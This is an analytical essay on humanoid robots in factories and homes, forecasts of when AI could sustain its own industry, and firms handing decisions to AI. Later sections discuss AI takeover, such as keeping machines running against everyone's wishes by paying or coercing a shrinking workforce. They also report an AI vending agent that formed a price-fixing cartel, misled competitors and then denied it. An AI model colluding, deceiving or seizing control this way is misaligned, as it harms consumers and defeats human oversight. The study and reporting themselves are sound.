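The German parts maker Schaeffler may use an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 humanoid robots in its plants by 2032, according to TimesLIVE's *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*. The estimate comes from the chief executive of Humanoid, the British company selling the robots. An initial rollout at two German sites runs from December 2026 to June 2027 and begins with moving boxes. Schaeffler will also sell Humanoid at least a million actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints, over five years. It gains if humanoids sell well, so it is a less neutral judge of them than an ordinary customer.

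Robots look faster in sellers' demonstrations. In May 2026 Figure had a robot and an employee compete at placing parcels on a moving belt with the barcode facing down. In ten hours the robot handled 12,732 parcels and the employee, who took lunch and toilet breaks, handled 12,924. Vedomosti's correspondent watched five minutes of the broadcast, in which the robot handled about 106 parcels, and saw two placed wrongly. That suggests an error rate of perhaps 2%, though the sample is very small. Workers at a robot training centre in Liuzhou, who had less incentive to impress, told Reuters that their machines sorted boxes and packed food at about 20% of human speed.

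### The ZhaoFeng workshop

ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings for cars, uses 15 Kuavo robots from Leju Robotics to load and unload parts at 15 workstations. The City News Service article on the project reads as favourable to it, but gives enough detail to check what the robots achieve.

A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, and a skilled worker takes about 15. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, the worker loads 1,920 parts. At 37.5 seconds a part, the robot loads 96 an hour, so it could replace that worker's shift if it ran 20 hours a day.

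The reported results are well below this. After a year in operation, the robots had run for about 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts, or about 60 an hour instead of 96. At that pace, a robot needs 32 hours to match an eight-hour shift. Stoppages, waiting for parts or slower running early in the project could explain the difference.

The robots also ran for few hours. If the 1,000 hours are the total for all 15 robots, each ran for about 67 hours in the year. If they are the average per robot, each ran for less than three hours a day. A skilled worker would load 60,000 parts in about 31 shifts, or six working weeks.

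The purchase price alone wouldn't rule out slow robots. The average humanoid cost just under 30,000 dollars in the first half of 2026. Two of them working 16 hours a day at ZhaoFeng's actual pace would do as much as one worker does in a shift, and would cost about 12,000 dollars a year if they lasted five years. Integration, repairs and attendants add to that, and can cost far more than the robot. Agility charges about 500,000 dollars for a trial of Digit at a customer's site.

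The number of attendants the robots need depends on how often they fail. The next table applies reported success rates to 15 robots that each handle 60 items an hour, on the assumption that a person needs two minutes to fix each failure.

| Robot and place | Reported success | Failures an hour, 15 robots | Attendants' time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMND 01 at Siemens | 90% | 90 | 180 minutes |
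| Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | 96% | 36 | 72 minutes |
| Digit at Schaeffler | 98% | 18 | 36 minutes |
| Kuavo at ZhaoFeng | 98% | 18 | 36 minutes |
| Agibot G2 at Longcheer | 99.99% | 0.09 | 11 seconds |

At 98% reliability, one attendant could look after about 25 robots, compared with 12 or 13 at 96% and only five at 90%, provided the failures didn't coincide. The rates come from makers and their customers, not independent tests, and they cover different tasks. The Digit figure, for instance, is from Agility's filing ahead of a stock market listing. The Agibot robot reached 99.99% over a 64-hour broadcast while performing 64,828 operations on an electronics line, so very high reliability is possible when the task hardly varies.

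ZhaoFeng's managers want to cut the loading time to 15 seconds. They are also considering having the robots prepare machines outside working hours, which could add two or three hours of production a day even if the robots are slower than people. City News Service expects it to take at least eight more years for humanoids to weld, paint, polish and fit wiring in car production.

### Household tasks

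In September 2026 Figure published results from 30 homes its robots had never seen. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. They succeeded in 56% of trials. A version trained the same way, but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, succeeded in 9%.

Figure reported both numbers itself. Comparing them is more informative than the 56% alone, because Figure kept the other training conditions the same. The comparison suggests that learning from recordings of people helps robots cope with new places, as those who favour large datasets predict. But these tasks are a weak test of Brooks's argument. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, had already explained that a robot can fold towels by pinching and pulling, without a sense of touch, because an error of one to three centimetres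 does no harm.

If a robot succeeded at each task 56% of the time and its failures were independent, it would finish all three without help about 18% of the time. A second attempt at each failed task would raise the chance to about 52%, provided the first attempt broke nothing. A household would still have to check the results.

The company 1X offers its NEO home robot for 20,000 dollars, or 499 dollars a month. Buyers can book a remote expert to supervise tasks that the robot cannot yet do alone. Such an expert could serve many households in turn, like the remote assistants for robotaxis, but would also see inside their homes.

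### Inspection and repair

Repair work combines most of the difficulties above because every fault is a little different. It has five steps, and robots have progressed much further on some than on others.

| Step | What robots and software do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Patrol fixed routes, take pictures and readings | Check places that robots cannot reach |
| Diagnosis | Compare readings with normal ones and raise an alarm | Find the cause of unfamiliar faults |
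| Access | Walk or roll on floors, fly past outdoor equipment | Climb poles, enter crawl spaces, move obstacles |
| Disassembly | Repeat known movements on known products | Free stuck or damaged parts |
| Repair | Swap standard parts in prepared places | Nearly everything else |

Hyundai has used robot dogs since 2021 to patrol its plants. They check whether equipment is working, look for oil spills and report objects on the floor. At the company's factory in Singapore, robot dogs followed workers and recorded what they did. AI compared the recordings with the correct procedure and raised an alarm when it found a mistake. In both cases, a person had to act on the result.

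Power companies fly drones along their lines to photograph damaged insulators and overgrown trees, but line crews replace the insulators. Data centres reduce the need for urgent repairs with software that detects a failing server and moves its work to others, so a technician can replace the part later. Robotic arms have long fetched tape cartridges from storage libraries, where every cartridge has the same shape and its own slot. A loose cable behind a server is harder for a robot to handle because it has no fixed shape or position.

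When a pump leaks, a camera may spot the oil, and vibration readings may suggest a worn seal. Somebody then has to cut the power, take off the guard, loosen a bolt that may have rusted, fit the new seal behind the casing and test the pump. Tightening a bolt without breaking it depends on feeling how it turns, often with the hand out of sight, as in Brooks's example of reaching into a bag.

Errors also add up across steps. A robot that did each of the five steps correctly 90% of the time would complete 59% of repairs, and one that managed 98% would complete 90%. A failed repair may leave the pump worse than before. The ZhaoFeng table gives no success rates for repairs, and success at moving boxes is a poor guide to success at repairs. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, concluded in October 2026 that humanoid robots still need human supervision for any work involving more complex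 manipulation or improvisation.

Firms also gain less from automating repairs than from automating repetitive tasks. A robot that loads parts is busy all day and produces its own training data, while one that mends pumps, lifts and switchboards would often be idle and would rarely get the same fault to repair twice. Lee gives the examples of climbing telephone poles and connecting fibres in crawl spaces, where a machine may do 99% of the work but an attendant has to be on site for the rest, and these attendants would be spread across the world.

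### Who repairs the robots

People repair the robots too. Figure 02 tended to overheat at BMW, and its tightly packed forearms made it hard to repair. Sacra reports that Figure used this experience to redesign the forearm and wrist electronics for Figure 03.

If a robot runs 120 hours a week, breaks down once every 200 hours and takes a technician four hours to fix, it needs 2.4 hours of repair a week. A technician working 40 hours a week can then look after about 17 robots, or about 83 if each breaks down only once every 1,000 hours. Better reliability therefore reduces the remaining human work, much as fewer calls for help do.

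Robots' reliability affects how much a factory can produce. One of ZhaoFeng's lines has up to 28 workstations. If robots ran all 28, each was available 98% of the time and any stoppage halted the line, the line would run only 57% of the time. At 99.9% availability, it would run 97% of the time. Factories can keep extra parts between stations so that one stoppage doesn't immediately halt the others, but this takes space and money. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* lists energy use, maintenance costs and durability among the things on which humanoids have to match traditional automation.

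The technology market research firm ABI Research reports a shortage of engineers who can install and support robots. It finds that most robotics projects fail during integration, commissioning and scaling rather than at purchase. It describes robotics as a service business as much as a hardware one, and says European customers expect engineers nearby. GXO's agreement with Apptronik fits this description, since GXO will pay for the robots as a service.

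Repairs also depend on foreign suppliers. In July 2026 the US government blocked authorisation of new foreign-made models of advanced robots (Ganglani, 2026, *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%*). The chipmaker Intel needed a one-year waiver to keep updating and maintaining some of the automated vehicles in its factories, and argued that no American alternative existed. US robot makers also rely on China for motors and batteries, and some start-ups have resorted to carrying parts home in their luggage. Chinese companies make about 95% of the world's humanoids, so IDC expects the rules to make the US humanoid market 58% smaller in 2030 than it would otherwise be.

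### From a working machine to wide use

Starship's delivery robots show that a machine can work well and still spread slowly. They are boxes on wheels that carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. Lee watched them at George Mason University in Virginia and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but most places still had none of its robots.

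Lee could not say exactly why, and thought that the hardware had needed no major breakthrough. He suspected a combination of reliability work, repair costs, the staff needed to look after the robots and low margins on each delivery. A robot that replaces a few minutes of a courier's time saves little, so even modest maintenance can use up the profit. In such cases, firms seeking profit automate more slowly, however good the machine is.

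Waymo had more money and a more valuable service to sell, since its cars save a driver's wage. Its difficulty was reliability. Lee recalls that ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict when it would reach 99.99%, which means making a hundred times fewer mistakes. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2026 it had the roughly 3,000 vehicles mentioned earlier. If it doubled its fleet every year, it would need more than eight years to reach a million. Each new city also needs permits, depots and staff.

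Humanoids might spread faster than robotaxis, because a factory can fence off a workstation without asking a city for permission, and the same robot can do many tasks once software improves. However, humanoids have to be shown to work on a wider range of tasks than a taxi, which only has to drive. Lee expects that once a working prototype has all the abilities of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Cotra puts more weight on production figures and, once a sufficiently capable robot was on sale, would extrapolate from them as forecasters do for solar panels and batteries.

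Manufacturers may not wait for such a robot. Lee thinks a simpler machine that does 90% of a task, with a person to bring it parts, will remain cheaper for most work. In that case, the number of industrial robots would keep growing while humanoids stayed rare, and the remaining workers would carry, connect and repair.

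## Whether machines could run industry without people

The people who carry parts, connect cables and repair machines can stop production by refusing to work, even if machines do nearly everything else. They would lose that power if machines could mine, build, power and repair everything they run on, as Critch expects. In 2026, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee debated how soon this might happen, and their forecasts were decades apart.

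### What self-sufficient AI would need

Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using the chips, power stations, factories and robots already in place. She prefers this milestone to AGI because people have stretched that term to cover much weaker systems.

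To keep running, the AI systems would need robots that could maintain power stations, the grid and data centres. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need more chips. Robots would have to dig high-purity quartz from specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and build data centres and power stations for the new chips. Later, the systems would need new science to replace materials that ran short and to cope with pollution from their own industry.

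AI systems could have all these abilities and still fail the test. If people were still building and running the power stations when they died, the AI systems might not get enough robots working before the grid failed. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies face little regulation, are eager to automate their own work and could take over the work of suppliers that moved too slowly. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

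An earlier paper, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), gave a far longer estimate. It concluded that AI could take more than a century to sustain itself at the technology level of the time, and less if people helped. Yamakawa listed 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, such as self-repair and the supply of spare parts, and used language models to rate how hard each would be. The list is more useful than the time estimate, because the ratings reflect only the common-sense judgments of 2024 chatbots.

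### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In April, Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, described three thresholds that machines could cross in any industry, based on how much output the industry would lose if people could no longer work in it. In every major industry, the loss would always have been total. Even in farming, where giving up machines would cut yields by well over 90%, the machines would stand idle without farmers.

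Machines reach adequacy when they can produce something unaided, however little. They reach parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. They reach supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner only slows the computer down. The figures in this table are invented to show the differences.

| Stage | People and machines together | Machines alone | People alone |
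|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 2 | 8 |
| Parity | 100 | 9 | 8 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 104 | 8 |

People can still matter a great deal when an industry reaches parity. In the table, losing the people at that stage cuts output by 91%, while losing the machines cuts it by 92%. Adequacy is easy to miss because no firm would hand work over to machines when they could only barely do it. Cotra wrote that she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy, though she doubted it.

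She applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, their equipment, power stations and everything else that AI runs on. Her median forecasts are early 2030 for parity in research and mid-2032 for parity in production, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Machines must reach adequacy before parity, so if her forecasts are right, AI could keep its own industry going, at least slowly, by mid-2032. That is sooner than she forecast in the debate with Lee, where she gave an even chance within ten years.

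Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a median of late 2034 for a harder milestone, in which machines reach parity both in AI production and in everything that wins wars. It also warns against reading the time between two medians as the expected wait. Its medians for parity in AI research and for AI that outdoes top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but it would expect a wait of only about 1.75 years if research parity arrived before 2035. The gap between the medians is longer because each forecast allows for some very long delays, which push the later median further out. If Cotra's forecasts have the same shape, people would have less than two and a half years to react between her two milestones.

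Her production dates are early because she expects research to speed up everything after it. According to her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, at research parity millions of AI researchers would be working where thousands of people work now. The systems they produced could learn new skills, including how to operate robots and run mines, from far less data than AI needs today. Reaching the production thresholds would then mainly mean installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. This is the weakest step in the forecast, because a system that learns quickly still has to practise in real mines and factories, and progress in software is a poor guide to how soon robot gearboxes will stop wearing out.

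Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, describes a fast and a slow path that AI progress might take. On the fast path, AI improves itself until it is vastly superhuman within months, while factories hardly change, and then invents whatever physical technology it needs. On the slow path, AI cannot improve that quickly until machines also make the chips and the power, so robots spread through industry first. People would have more warning on the slow path because they would see factories change. Cotra suspects that most people who do not worry about extinction expect neither.

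### Robots' minds, bodies and repairs

Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it will never exist. His main reason is that machines that already work, such as Starship's robots and Waymo's cars, have spread slowly. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a more recent forecast from Ege Erdil, who expects most people to grow richer under full automation. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027.

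Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra suspects it is mostly their control software, in which case better AI would make existing robots useful at once, and the limit would be how many there are. If it is their hands and motors, firms would have to wait for new hardware however good the AI became. Cotra would like to know whether 100 million dollars could buy a great robot hand. If it could, hands are poor because nobody has had a reason to pay for better ones, and they should improve quickly once somebody does.

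The evidence so far is mixed on whether robots need complex hands. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, note that software has often made up for crude hardware, as when Physical Intelligence carried out high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But they report that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, which would be an unnecessary expense if simple grippers were enough.

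Durability matters more to Lee's forecast. He describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. A human body can work for 10 to 30 years. A robot that could do the job would still not pay for itself if it had to return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor.

Without people, a robot population could survive only if its robots lasted long enough to build their own replacements. Suppose that making one robot takes 5,000 hours of robot work, including its share of the mining, the parts and the upkeep of the factory. A robot that lasts 20,000 hours could then replace itself and make three more. If robots lasted only 4,000 hours, the population would shrink however many robots people had left behind.

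Lee suspects that some of the body's advantages come from being alive, because cells, unlike steel, can repair themselves. Similarly, he notes, aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build one that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Cotra replies that self-sufficient AI might not need ordinary robots, because very intelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably find an alternative, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop. They also disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than people could make such discoveries, a question that robot trials cannot settle.

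### What chip workers know

Lee's other main argument concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

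Cotra answers that chipmakers would already have trained AI on what those workers do, because automating their work would be profitable. She adds that AI might become good enough at learning to work it out again by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. In Lee's thought experiment, nobody has recorded anything before the experts vanish, which makes it harsher than the future Cotra expects. Lee accepts that some AI system might by then have the information that the others need.

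They then argued about whether chipmakers would gain enough from replacing staff to make it worthwhile. Lee said that doing so would save only salaries unless the factory also ran much faster, and he assumed that most routine tasks in chip factories were already automated. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects.

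Suppose a chip factory sells chips worth 10 billion dollars a year and employs 3,000 people at 100,000 dollars each. Replacing all of them saves 300 million dollars, or 3% of sales. But if only a shortage of trained staff prevents the company from opening a second factory, machines that could do the work would be worth billions. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable. He was less sure that robots would help, because expanding in America may be difficult mainly because Taiwanese experts' knowledge is hard to pass on. But that difficulty would also give chipmakers a strong reason to record the knowledge, which would make Cotra's first answer more likely to come true.

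### Obscure suppliers and the last one per cent

Chips are an easy case because so much money depends on them. Collier asked about the thousands of suppliers further back in the supply chain, which have less reason to automate. Suppose a firm that makes a special valve employs 20 people at 45,000 dollars each. A purpose-built automated line costing 10 million dollars would take 11 years to pay for itself, so the firm keeps its workers. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because companies trained them on a very wide range of text, and she expects physical work to follow the same pattern. The valve maker could then rent a robot that other firms had already paid to develop.

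Demand for robots quickly reaches obscure suppliers, such as the makers of gearboxes. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into a strong, slow movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million of the planetary type a year. At six planetary reducers per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, because Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily and accepting low margins. But a firm can meet more orders by hiring, so the growth in gearbox output does not show that the firms are replacing their workers.

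Lee doubts that robots would take over the last part of the work, even where that would be profitable. He expects companies to keep people for it and expand the whole system, which can keep the number of workers high indefinitely. If machines take over 99% of the work of 10 million people, 100,000 workers are still needed. If the industry then grows a hundredfold, it needs 10 million again.

For this reason Lee sees humanoid robots as an early sign of whether machines can replace people. If robotics improves quickly but factories build few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. If humanoids can fill a growing share of jobs, he could imagine them doing everything a decade or so later. Cotra thinks specialised machines could also reduce the need for people, and would watch how much of the work at TSMC and in power stations people still do.

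### The arithmetic of scale

A large population of robots could exist within ten years if production kept growing at rates the industry has already reached. In February, CGTN's *More vendors will join* (2026) reported a forecast that companies would ship more than 62,500 humanoid robots in 2026. The table starts from that number and does not account for robots wearing out.

| Year | Built that year, if output doubles yearly | Total built | Built that year, if output quadruples yearly | Total built |
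|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 62,500 | 62,500 | 62,500 | 62,500 |
| 2028 | 250,000 | 440,000 | 1 million | 1.3 million |
| 2030 | 1 million | 1.9 million | 16 million | 21 million |
| 2032 | 4 million | 7.9 million | 256 million | 341 million |
| 2036 | 64 million | 128 million | 65 billion | 87 billion |

The total passes 100 million in 2036 with yearly doubling, or early in 2032 with yearly quadrupling. Quadrupling would have to slow well before 2036, because at that rate factories would build about eight robots that year for every person alive.

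Other forecasts of humanoid robot numbers for 2026 vary widely. Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000, according to The Standard, and Smart Analytics Global nearly 60,000, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Bank of America expected 90,000, Fortune (2026) reported, and the market research firm Berg Insight only 16,000, according to I-Connect007. If production doubled every year, the total would also pass 100 million in 2036 starting from 90,000, and in 2038 starting from 16,000. The growth rate affects the date more than the starting point does. Berg Insight expects slower growth, to 26 million a year by 2040, and if production kept growing at that rate, the total would pass 100 million only in about 2041.

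Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid robot production quadrupled each year between 2022 and 2025, doubling every six months to reach about 16,000 in 2025. They call this starting point anomalous because it is tiny and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Forecasters expect growth closer to doubling each year. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) puts it at nearly 95% a year until 2030.

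Limits on factories and parts would probably keep humanoid robot production from quadrupling every year for long. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand rises sharply. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Building 10 million humanoids a year would need roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 staff. They conclude that factories could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would need unusual luck. Quadrupling every year would require 16 million in 2030, while doubling would require only one million.

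Wear reduces these totals less than might be expected while production grows quickly. On the doubling path, if each robot lasted three years, 112 million of the 128 million would still work at the end of 2036, because factories would have built most of them recently. But if each lasted a week, as in Lee's example of the worn-out elbow, about 1.2 million would be working at any time. Wear matters more once growth stops. At a steady output of 50 million a year, the number of working robots would level off at 150 million if each lasted three years.

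Nobody knows how many robots self-sufficient AI would need. Cotra speaks of millions, and Lee of 100 million to a billion. On the doubling path, the total passes 10 million in 2033 and 100 million three years later. The date of self-sufficiency therefore depends less on how many robots are needed than on whether they can do the work, which in a power station includes mending pumps as well as carrying boxes.

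Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even poor ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments in 2026 are on course to be three or four times Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025, which looks like such a rise. But most of the robots still do no real-world work, so the count reflects curiosity and subsidies more than usefulness. The number of robots doing paid work and the time between their breakdowns would be better measures of usefulness.

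### Robots that build robots

These projections assume that people run the factories. If robots could do all the work of making robots, the number of workers would no longer limit production. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the organisation labels a rough research note, estimates how fast industry might then grow.

Forethought describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so it can advise them as they work. Forethought expects this to raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive, firms would be about three times as well run, and the number of manual workers would double as office workers lost their jobs and took up manual work. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and factories full of different machines together produce all the parts for more factories. In the third,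 the machines become microscopic, since small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

The world's robots last took six years to double in number. Forethought estimates that the first doubling in the second stage would take about a year, or perhaps a few years. One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturing adds about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of its buildings and equipment, so the sector would take about two years to reproduce them. Better management by AI might cut that time by a factor of two to four, while slow construction would lengthen it somewhat.

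The other method is to estimate how soon a robot would earn back its price. A US manual worker earns about 40,000 dollars a year. A robot that worked day and night, twice as productively as an average worker, would do work worth about 240,000 dollars a year. If it cost 100,000 dollars, it would pay for itself in five months. But new robots need new factories. Firms normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years, and if the number of factories had to double every year, they would have to recover the whole cost in one. Including this and the extra expense of building quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, though cheap AI labour could reduce it to about one.

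Growth would then speed up, because industries usually cut their costs as they produce more. Forethought expects the cost of robots to halve after their number has doubled one to five times, and this halving would double their growth rate. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take under different assumptions.

| Doublings before growth speeds up twofold | If the first doubling takes one year | If the first doubling takes two years |
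|---|---|---|
| Growth never speeds up | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 4 years |

Forethought thinks the number of robots might, at the fastest, double in days or weeks. Some creatures with brains already multiply that quickly. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Energy would probably be the final limit. If robots were as efficient as human bodies, 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion of them, or more than 12,000 for each person alive today.

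These figures are far less certain than the arithmetic suggests. The learning rates come mainly from other industries, and the only one for robots comes from an investment firm that did not publish its raw data. Forethought also acknowledges that one kind of equipment with a slower learning rate could hold back all the rest. Chip factories or mines might be examples. Above all, the calculation begins only after robots can do all the physical work, which is the point that Cotra and Lee dispute. It offers little help in predicting when that might happen, but it suggests that governments might have only a few years afterwards to respond.

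### How many people the machines would still need

Machines might need very few people well before they could do without them entirely. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee did not disagree. Cotra would like somebody to map all of AI production, count how many people could disappear without affecting it, and track that number over time.

The number of people needed to run the machines matters because a smaller group is easier to control. If an AI system, or a person using one, tried to keep the machines running against everybody else's wishes, paying 5,000 people a million dollars each would cost 5 billion dollars a year, which a large company could afford. Paying 20 million people the same would cost 20 trillion. Threats would also be easier to carry out against thousands of people than against millions. Cotra thinks that once the number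 falls to thousands or hundreds, a few people who cooperate, willingly or under coercion, become an important part of how AI might take over.

A few thousand engineers could halt the production of advanced chips today by refusing to work, because nobody else knows how to do their jobs. Power workers could also stop the chips already built. Anyone who wanted to keep AI running without general consent would need all these groups to cooperate, and each kind of work that machines take over leaves one fewer group that could refuse.

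Lee doubts that the number of people needed will fall to thousands soon, because people would still have to be on site wherever machines could not finish the work, for instance at a mine in Chile. He thinks the total would be in the tens of millions but is unsure. More worryingly, he concedes that an AI model could make all the important decisions in a society a decade or longer before robots could do everything, while people with cameras and earpieces followed its instructions. He hopes that people would not put up with this.

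This is close to Forethought's first stage, in which AI directs human workers because doing so raises output. Firms would have a commercial reason to adopt this arrangement, and the workers would still have jobs. People would no longer make the decisions, but in practice they could still stop work for as long as nothing could replace them. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for essential physical tasks.

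Yamakawa suggests that humanity might deliberately delay machine self-sufficiency to keep its bargaining power. Firms would not do this on their own, because each would save wages by replacing its last repair workers, while everyone would share the loss of bargaining power. Similarly, in the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a firm that lays off workers ignores the sales its competitors lose. A government could require human staff at power stations or chip factories, but its economy would grow more slowly than those of countries that did not. Yamakawa also warns that if AI systems came to value their own survival, holding them back could deepen a conflict between them and people.

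## Whether firms and governments are handing decisions to machines

At a café in Stockholm, an AI system has taken over the manager's decisions. It orders the supplies and sends instructions to two baristas, who still make the coffee. Lee worries that whole societies could come to work this way, with AI making the decisions while people do the physical work. Handing over decisions is different from replacing labour, since a robot can take over a welder's job while an engineer still chooses what to weld.

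### Degrees of delegation

A firm can give a machine more or less authority over the same piece of work.

| Degree | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a task | Carries out a step that people have specified | Decide what happens and when |
| Recommending | Suggests an action | Choose whether to take it |
| Deciding with approval | Chooses an action and prepares it | Agree or refuse before it happens |
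| Deciding alone | Chooses and acts | Set goals and limits, and perhaps check later |

Reports often fail to distinguish between these degrees. In 2026 the start-up Andon Labs, which experiments with letting AI systems run real businesses, announced that an AI manager called Luna had dismissed a worker at its San Francisco shop, Andon Market. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways". People at the company reviewed the advice and carried out the dismissal, so by the table's definitions the decision was made by people.

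Approval can also become a formality. A manager who has to approve 240 orders in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If the manager nearly always agrees, the machine has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, even though the firm's rules require the manager's signature.

Managers hand over more authority when they stop specifying the method. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an AI agent to shorten the time it takes to fill vacancies and leaves it to make every choice about how. Organisations have responded by setting up oversight committees and naming a responsible executive, but according to the article these measures achieve less than they appear to.

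Company surveys tend to cover whether firms use AI agents, which reveals little about the decisions those agents may make alone. Records of how people use agents are more informative. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40%, but also interrupted it more often. Many had apparently moved from approving steps in advance to watching the agent and intervening when needed. Programmers can undo most mistakes, so their habits are a poor guide to how a bank or hospital would delegate.

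### Trading, prices and hiring

Trading firms have let software buy and sell shares on its own for many years, because a person approving each order would be too slow to profit. People set limits beforehand, but those limits can fail faster than anyone can react. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital lost more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes before staff stopped it. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, an exchange's automatic safeguard, following rules that people had written, paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

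Pricing software can find profitable strategies that its owners would not be allowed to choose. Stephanie Assad and her co-authors studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted such software. Profit margins rose only where a station had local competitors. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software, which suggests that it weakened competition. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite other research showing that pricing algorithms can learn to collude without instructions to do so.

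AI agents have done the same in simulations. Andon Labs had several of them run competing vending machines. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, organised a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to 3 dollars, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. The researchers had asked it to make a profit, and it did. In a separate test without competitors, the same model turned 500 dollars into about 8,000 on average. An owner in that position would keep the money, as Davidson expects, but would not have made the decision that broke the law.

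Employers have been more cautious about handing over hiring decisions. *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, describes an experiment in which an AI system interviewed some of about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to be offered a job and also more likely to stay for at least a month.

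### Businesses run by AI

Managing a whole business is a harder test because it involves many kinds of decisions, and their results may take weeks to appear. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices that an AI system called Claudius ran with help from Andon Labs. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff persuaded Claudius to sell tungsten cubes at a loss. In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, few weeks ended in a loss.

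Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures. Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and it could not pay for anything without checking with a person. Adding an AI chief executive helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. People still had to stock the shelves and prevent mistakes, including an illegal contract to fix the future price of onions. When Anthropic let journalists test the system, they persuaded it to give stock away. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports losses of over 1,000 dollars from the trials.

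Luna, an AI system that runs a shop for Andon Labs, has more authority and a larger budget. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at 7,500 dollars a month and gave Luna 100,000 dollars, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day on orders, prices and staff schedules, most of them made without human input. Luna refers uncertainties about strategy and broken tools to a human board.

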